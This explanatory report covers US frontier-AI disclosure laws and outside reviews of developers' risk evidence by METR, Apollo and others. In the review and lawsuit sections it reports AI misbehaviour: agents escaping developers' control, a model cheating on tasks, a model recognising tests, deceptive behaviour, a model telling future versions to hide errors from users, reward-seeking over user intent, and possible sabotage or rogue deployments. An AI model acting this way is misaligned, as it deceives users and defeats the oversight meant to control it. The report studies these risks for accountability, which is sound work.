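California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where developers give similar information directly to regulators. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

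California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, reviews its assessments before deployment and uses third parties. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

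The statute does not specify how detailed a summary must be. A one-line statement that a model is below a threshold, like OpenAI's on AI self-improvement, arguably counts as a summary of a result, even if it omits the number of runs and any information about elicitation. A developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so.

A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. They could matter a good deal, because a company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside can test it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident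 poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check what developers disclose. An earlier draft would have required annual audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's advocacy paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems likely for evaluation results, since the attorney general would need some reason to suspect that a summary was wrong before investigating it.

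SB 53 makes it easier to investigate a summary once someone suspects a problem. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

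Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with external reviewers. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification was voluntary, and a certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm its model caused. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and a way to report misconduct. In those versions, neither bill would have required frontier developers to disclose evaluation results. AB 1405 would have been more useful alongside a law that required audits, but SB 53 no longer required them.

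### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

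International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither is brought directly under SB 53. The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. These penalties are far below SB 53's maximum, but the older laws let the state challenge how OpenAI tested its models as well as what it disclosed.

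The complaint also includes information not available from a system card. It alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but OpenAI reported these cases itself, and International Business Times UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, which may be how it learned the figure.

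SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report most of these cases. If nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion, an incident generally counts as critical only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without deceiving its developer could fall outside the definition.

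### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to largely follow California's SB 53, with public summaries and no mandatory audit. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that members of the public cannot sue under the Act.

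The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same template and adds an audit requirement. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's main disclosure and safety duties. The bill passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to five, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

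The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe how the auditor worked. The audit mostly checks whether the developer keeps its commitments. Developers write their own frameworks, so one with vague thresholds could pass more easily than one that narrowly missed precise thresholds. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

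The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. It can require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Evaluation results should count as necessary, because an auditor can't easily tell whether a company assessed a model against its thresholds without seeing the assessment. But the Act doesn't mention transcripts, test logs or access to the model, and a developer could argue that a written summary is enough. In that case, auditors may see much the same summaries as the public. If they receive the more detailed evidence, the Illinois audits could include some of what Brundage and colleagues call for at AAL-2, their "moderate" level of assurance.

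Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The Act nevertheless exempts unredacted audit reports the state holds from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected the state to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in an investigation.

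The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's results. Skipping the audit is a violation. An unfavourable audit isn't itself penalised, but the attorney general can seek penalties if the failures it describes broke the developer's own framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for the largest developers. By comparison, the EU could fine a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million.

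### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would go further than Illinois by having outsiders judge whether a developer's protections are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors want one national standard instead of differing state laws.

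Under the bill, an independent verifier would have to find that a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The verifier could therefore reject a weak framework that an Illinois auditor might have to accept. To judge the protocols soundly, it would need to see detailed evaluation results. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, explains that the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke their licences for poor work. Fathom also wants the government to have more power to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

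CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the bill was still before lawmakers in September, when OpenAI backed its audit requirement without endorsing the whole bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators have also worked on a separate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies.

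### Voluntary arrangements

Governments see some evidence through agreements that no statute requires. In August 2024 the US institute now called CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest possible safety improvements to the companies. The UK's AISI also tests models by agreement and has no statutory power to demand access to them. These agreements can give governments deeper access than the state laws require, as the two institutes' work on safety filters showed. But a developer doesn't break any disclosure law if it refuses to share something or stops sharing it.

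In June 2026 President Trump ordered that another voluntary scheme be set up for the government to examine frontier models before release. By autumn the White House seemed to favour what Trump called "self-policing", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recounts. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

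The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent board committee will receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems. According to the accord's text, most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

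The Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company can therefore decide what its auditor sees. OpenAI has tied its programme of embedded assessments to the audit commitment. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the Accord doesn't require anyone to pass them on to the government or the public. A company whose auditor found serious faults could fix them without telling anyone outside and still meet every commitment it made at the White House.

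## What have reviewers found when shown non-public evidence?

Few outsiders have a legal right to see a developer's evaluation results, so most of what the public knows about them comes from reviews that developers have agreed to. METR, which has carried out several, takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published reviews of three of Anthropic's arguments that its models posed little risk. It accepted the main conclusion each time, though in the third review it judged the evidence too weak to support that conclusion. METR also found a miscounted survey and prompted Anthropic to correct a wrong answer about training.

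### Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025

The first review covered "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This is the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, contributes to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the announcement of the report, presents it as practice for duties that might later become part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing risk as its models improve.

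Anthropic considered nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It relied heavily on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks during them, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

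METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave METR. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of the risk report and its planned redactions. It also shared a draft review by its internal stress-testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR could question staff in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

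METR then asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, similar to one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. The checklist set out ten assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on, and Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests at any point in training. Others were that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside Anthropic, and that the company had held back nothing that researchers would consider essential.

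METR couldn't verify these answers from the checklist alone, so it looked for other ways to check them. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed checklist, presumably so that someone could spot a mistake. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, who gave it no reason to suspect a substantial inconsistency. The method is good, but one employee can't confirm ten answers about a large company's training methods, and METR couldn't publish the answers for anyone else to check.

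Written questions from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model's written reasoning is good evidence about its aims only if training hasn't taught it what to write. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, which staff can make when they summarise a complicated training process.

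Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions, using four tests:

- **Scope.** How much had Anthropic removed, and what kind of material was it?
- **Justification.** Did METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
- **Balance.** Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality.** Did any redacted passage bear on a substantive disagreement between METR and Anthropic?

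The redactions were fairly small and covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed between generations. METR agreed that the material was either commercially sensitive or open to misuse, and thought that publishing it would have improved safety little or not at all. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers could be fairly sure that nothing was missing from the rest of the text.

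The only redactions that affected METR's own assessment covered Anthropic's estimates of how much more "effective compute" went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. The measure combines computing power with improvements in method, and a modest increase would suggest that the new model was not dramatically more capable. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the figures private but recommended that it summarise them, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared. METR could not directly verify the estimates, so it took this part of the argument partly on trust.

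METR rated Anthropic's claims on adequacy of information, analytical rigour and agreement. Adequacy of information covered whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily have filled. Analytical rigour covered whether the reasoning supported the claim and whether Anthropic was suitably confident. Agreement covered whether the claim was well supported, by Anthropic's evidence or by anyone else's, so METR could agree with a claim that Anthropic had argued badly. METR agreed with the main conclusion about Opus 4, but found at least one significant, non-critical problem under each of the other two ratings.

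An earlier draft of METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic had revised its report to address many of the original issues and had answered others in conversation or in writing. METR also added some new issues, so it must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23. The published review doesn't list the dropped issues, so readers mostly can't tell how weak Anthropic's first draft was.

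One of the remaining significant issues was that Anthropic argued some kinds of sabotage were too complicated for Opus 4 without explaining how it had worked out what they would require. METR pointed out that existing models could conceivably sabotage safety research or poison training data if a company took no precautions. A minor issue concerned jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought this was barely evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick.

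METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic could inspect the review before publication. It made no changes.

### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

The second review covered a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR a draft on 11 February 2026, and METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. METR sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed the revision as well. This time METR published both reviews. METR (2026) recommends reading the first, because it assesses the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

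The second version, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), lists two significant and six minor issues that the revision resolved. One of the significant issues resembled METR's complaint from October. Anthropic had not said clearly enough, ideally in a testable form, what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Publishing both versions lets readers see that the report had problems and that the revision improved it.

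Anthropic made five redactions, labelling four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR would have added "operational security" to the public safety label. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have downsides for Anthropic and tell the public little more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

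METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the other information it shared in private correspondence. This is a gap in the four tests, because a company can omit an awkward fact from its report and then have nothing to redact.

Anthropic had used a model to scan its training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, for any that rewarded seeking power. It told METR in correspondence that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, but that staff had done a basic check of those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. This and other details led METR to downgrade an issue from significant to minor.

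Anthropic also disclosed faults in an experiment that tested whether the model could complete a hidden task while doing ordinary work, so the model's real performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about tests that a model might recognise as tests. Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals partly by putting Opus 4.6 in simulated situations that might tempt a badly behaved model to misbehave. It argued that generating new scenarios for each run largely dealt with the problem. METR expected that models could still tell the scenarios were artificial. It thought the results were not very informative without knowing how often Opus 4.6 noticed and how it behaved when it did. METR marked itself "uncertain"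 about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such an assessment.

There was also some evidence that the assessment had missed problems. While measuring the length of task Opus 4.6 could complete, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. Outside researchers had reported deceptive behaviour in a simulated business. These problems were low-severity, but METR thought Anthropic's tests might have missed others, some of them possibly worse.

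Overall, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could veto publication of the review because the two sides were still piloting the process, but it did not do so. The only redaction was to reword one minor issue, because the original wording would have revealed too much about how training had changed.

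### The staff survey, May 2026

METR's third review dealt with a different danger, that AI systems able to do scientific research without people might speed up the development of weapons or of still more powerful AI. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily take over the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

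Anthropic's automated tests could no longer establish whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, because the company's models had reached the top scores on most of them. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff instead. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into such a replacement within three months.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that the staff survey result established little, because the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have put the chance at 40%, and Anthropic could still have reported a score of 0 out of 16. A survey meant to show that a risk is very low needs an option for "very low", and METR suggested adding "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

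The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the company's next safety level. The heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that employees could answer such a question well, because its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effects on their work.

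Five respondents had initially given less reassuring answers. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and explained that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not question the people who had given reassuring answers. People in either group could have misunderstood, so correcting only the less reassuring answers would tend to lower the apparent risk even if nobody applied pressure. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and these gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

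One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had still counted the missing answer as a negative. METR wrote that it would have been more accurate to say that one participant did not answer directly and the other 15, after the follow-ups, put the chance below 50%. One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the overall result, but the public could not have found the error because Anthropic disclosed the missing answer only in correspondence with METR.

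METR also disputed the argument that Anthropic built on the survey. METR thought AI research would probably be automated earlier than dangerous research in other fields, but Anthropic had not explained why, and METR wanted to see a case for it. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for example by writing all the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people still chose the direction.

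Despite these problems, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its other evidence came from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from several months of public use without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately sent METR further information, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but insufficient on its own. METR (2026) states that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in the original risk report.

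The timing of the outside evidence further weakens Anthropic's case. Months of uneventful public use can reassure a reviewer in May, but that evidence did not exist when the company was deciding whether to release the model in February. A model used only inside a company has no public use to learn from, so the developer's own evidence has to be good enough.

As with the second review, METR published an original and an updated version. In the original, it recorded the miscounted answer as a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR removed that issue from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It also dropped a minor complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements the survey asked about. The more serious criticisms of the survey and the argument remain in both versions. METR again recommends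 the original. Someone who read only the summary of the updated review would learn that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and would have to read a footnote to find out why.

According to METR, Anthropic therefore responded mostly by correcting the wording and supplying more detail. Before the review, Anthropic had already acknowledged that it expected such assessments "to become substantially more ambiguous in the future". It again could have vetoed publication but did not.

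### Checking an argument or building one

In all three cases METR started from an argument Anthropic had written. Anthropic chose which dangers to discuss and what evidence to present, and METR looked for weaknesses. This is a fairly efficient way to use outsiders. The developer has to present its reasoning in a form that others can challenge, and a small team can then find a missing answer or a bad inference within a few weeks, which the developer can fix.

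The drawback is that the developer sets the limits of the review. METR examined the section on automated R&D in the February report but did not review the two on chemical and biological weapons. It also lacked the expertise to investigate in depth whether AI research was an early indicator for those fields. Someone told that "METR reviewed the report" could easily assume it had checked all of this. A reviewer working through a developer's list of dangers is also less likely to notice one the developer left out.

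In an independent assessment, the reviewer chooses the question, decides what evidence it needs, runs its own tests and reaches its own conclusion. This takes longer and requires more access, and the reviewer can make mistakes that a developer's staff would have caught. It is still better when the developer's argument is weak. METR had already moved partway towards this approach in May, when it accepted a conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report.

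### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a fuller independent assessment in early 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. It aimed to judge whether AI agents used inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes what four companies provided to METR. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report on all four.

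Because METR assessed each company as a whole instead of tying its review to a product launch, it could examine models that were not yet public or that the company never intended to release. METR also planned to repeat the assessment periodically, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by delaying a launch.

METR organised the evidence under means (what harmful actions agents were able to take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make those deployments robust enough to survive serious efforts to find and stop them. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

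This conclusion is compatible with METR's review of Opus 4.6 from the same period, which called the risk of catastrophe very low. It may sound more alarming, but a small rogue deployment that staff can shut down falls far short of a catastrophe. When METR could choose its own question, however, it asked a different one, and the answer gives a clearer warning about how the risks were developing.

The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before planned publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR therefore had more independence than in its reviews of Anthropic's reports, where the company could veto publication.

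METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies finished, but they cannot tell whether any others dropped out. The option to leave could also have given companies some influence over METR, which would not have wanted to lose a participant late in the process.

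The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. METR was also fairly selective about which redactions it challenged.

METR itself sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with developers. It stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it distorted them. But readers can't tell which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards, and publishing that might have embarrassed the company into improving.

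METR wanted later assessments to follow clearer standards for what the reviewer and the public should see. It planned to run a similar process in late 2026.

### Anthropic's August report and the next assessment

Anthropic published a new risk report in August 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an external review of the report but had not done so. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude in the main section on misaligned models. A model's review of its own developer's argument may help find mistakes, but it does not replace a review by an outsider.

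METR still reviewed two sections. The first review, on misalignment, followed the older pattern, and Anthropic could veto or redact what Jurkovic and colleagues wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made small changes in response to its comments but did not alter any conclusion.

The other review, on automated R&D, was part of a much larger investigation. METR lists a second risk assessment exercise for August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, appears to be the result, since the dates match. The assessment covers one company, whereas the first exercise covered four. It concentrates on how much AI speeds up the development of better AI, one of three subjects that METR now recommends assessing. The other two are whether a developer's internal agents show signs of misalignment and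 whether they could get away with serious harm.

METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation. Anthropic gave it internal test scores, data on how it trained its models, and interviews with the people building them, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

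Some of the supporting evidence is public. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate drew partly on three unreleased models that outsiders could not have tested. METR was also confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the change.

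Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. This estimate deserves little weight because it came from informal Slack polls and interviews, and METR had warned in May that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. The benchmark scores are better evidence, though they cover only tasks that are easy to measure.

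Anthropic set an early warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR, as noted earlier, thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' findings as showing that Anthropic had already done so. None of the three earlier reviews had cast such doubt on one of Anthropic's main conclusions.

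The result also supports METR's point from May that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. According to The Indian Express, people still controlled the research at Anthropic, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous AI work would soon play a larger role. Progress had apparently doubled in speed even with people in control.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included METR's analysis of what might stop the acceleration. In October 2025, by contrast, METR had found that only a few redacted estimates and details affected its assessment.

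Anthropic's reason is serious, because details of how a company has doubled its rate of progress would be valuable to any competitor, and publishing them might spread the acceleration that worried METR. METR partly made up for the omissions by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, which they often could not know with the Frontier Risk Report.

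The redactions have caused some confusion. METR describes a right to remove non-public information, which differs from rewriting a reviewer's findings, but Deutschlandfunk Nova's *KI beschleunigt ihre eigene Entwicklung* (2026) said that Anthropic had revised the content of the assessment.

The larger difficulty is that, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same evidence might have estimated a figure well above or below 80%, but nobody outside the two organisations can make that estimate from what METR was able to publish.

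## What may evaluators working inside a company see and publish?

METR's staff at Anthropic can use much the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, and they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations, signed in November 2026, cover narrower questions, and at least one lets OpenAI choose which employees the evaluators may interview. Both companies can remove confidential evidence from what evaluators publish, so the public may not see the reasons for the evaluators' conclusions.

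### Who had the last word in 2025

In 2025, people who tested an unreleased OpenAI model needed the company's permission to publish their findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a nondisclosure agreement covered pre-release results, but that anyone could test a released model and publish freely. Its system cards carried excerpts from evaluators' reports, with OpenAI "having the final say for what content goes in System Cards". Sometimes OpenAI wrote its own summary of the findings and showed it to the evaluator first. The evaluator could point out factual errors but couldn't insist that OpenAI keep a caveat.

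Other developers had different rules. According to a later comparison by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review and possible redactions, and the Chinese developer Z.ai didn't require approval once the model was released. Google DeepMind let outside testers choose their methods, but its own experts rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports. It didn't name the testers, so readers couldn't ask them whether they agreed with the ratings.

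SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, publishes its own findings so that it doesn't depend on the system card. Where disclosure is appropriate, it releases a report or statement alongside the developer's to prevent its findings from being taken out of context. Developers see the draft and can point out confidential business information, but SecureBio does not let them remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone make a weapon. It tells readers whether redactions materially affect its conclusions and whether it had too little access to judge something. However, these are SecureBio's own rules, and a developer that dislikes them can decline to share its model.

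### Why evaluators wanted to come inside

The right to publish is less useful if evaluators test a model late. Outside testers finished testing GPT-5 after OpenAI's staff were already using it widely, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison.

Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing only the finished model isn't enough. First, a model can do serious harm while only the developer's staff can use it, for example by trying to corrupt the training of its successor. Second, the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Evaluators can't check these procedures by questioning the model. Third, a finished model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

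Training records can reveal problems that are hard to reproduce later. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An outsider with only the finished model would have had to get it to repeat this behaviour. Other problems develop gradually: joint research by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. An evaluator has to compare several versions from the same training run to see such a trend. Apollo had earlier proposed "training-run assessments", in which outsiders would also examine the training tasks, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning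 signs.

Access to this much material could leave evaluators with no clear question to answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore organises the work around safety claims that the developer makes and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. This would help address Cotra's complaint that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly check.

In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the claims concern "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence before it can safely continue:

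- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- No model ever attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect reasoning that led to it.

A single transcript of an attempt would refute the claim about internal use, but confirming the claim is very hard. Suppose models had attempted subversion ten times in a million sessions, and evaluators read 10,000 sessions at random. Each attempt would have a 99% chance of falling outside the sample, so the evaluators would miss all ten about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Searching for suspicious sessions would work better, but the result would then depend on how well the search works. An honest evaluator could probably report only that a good search had found nothing.

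Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

### The September pledges and the October talks

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI development and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. He wanted them to have access like an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day, and within days OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

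Others soon proposed more detailed terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. GovAI also argues that embedding can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls. In their open letter on minimum conditions, evaluators ask for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. By October, the letter had more than 200 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

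In private, both companies sought more control than the pledges implied. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at another developer at the same time. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

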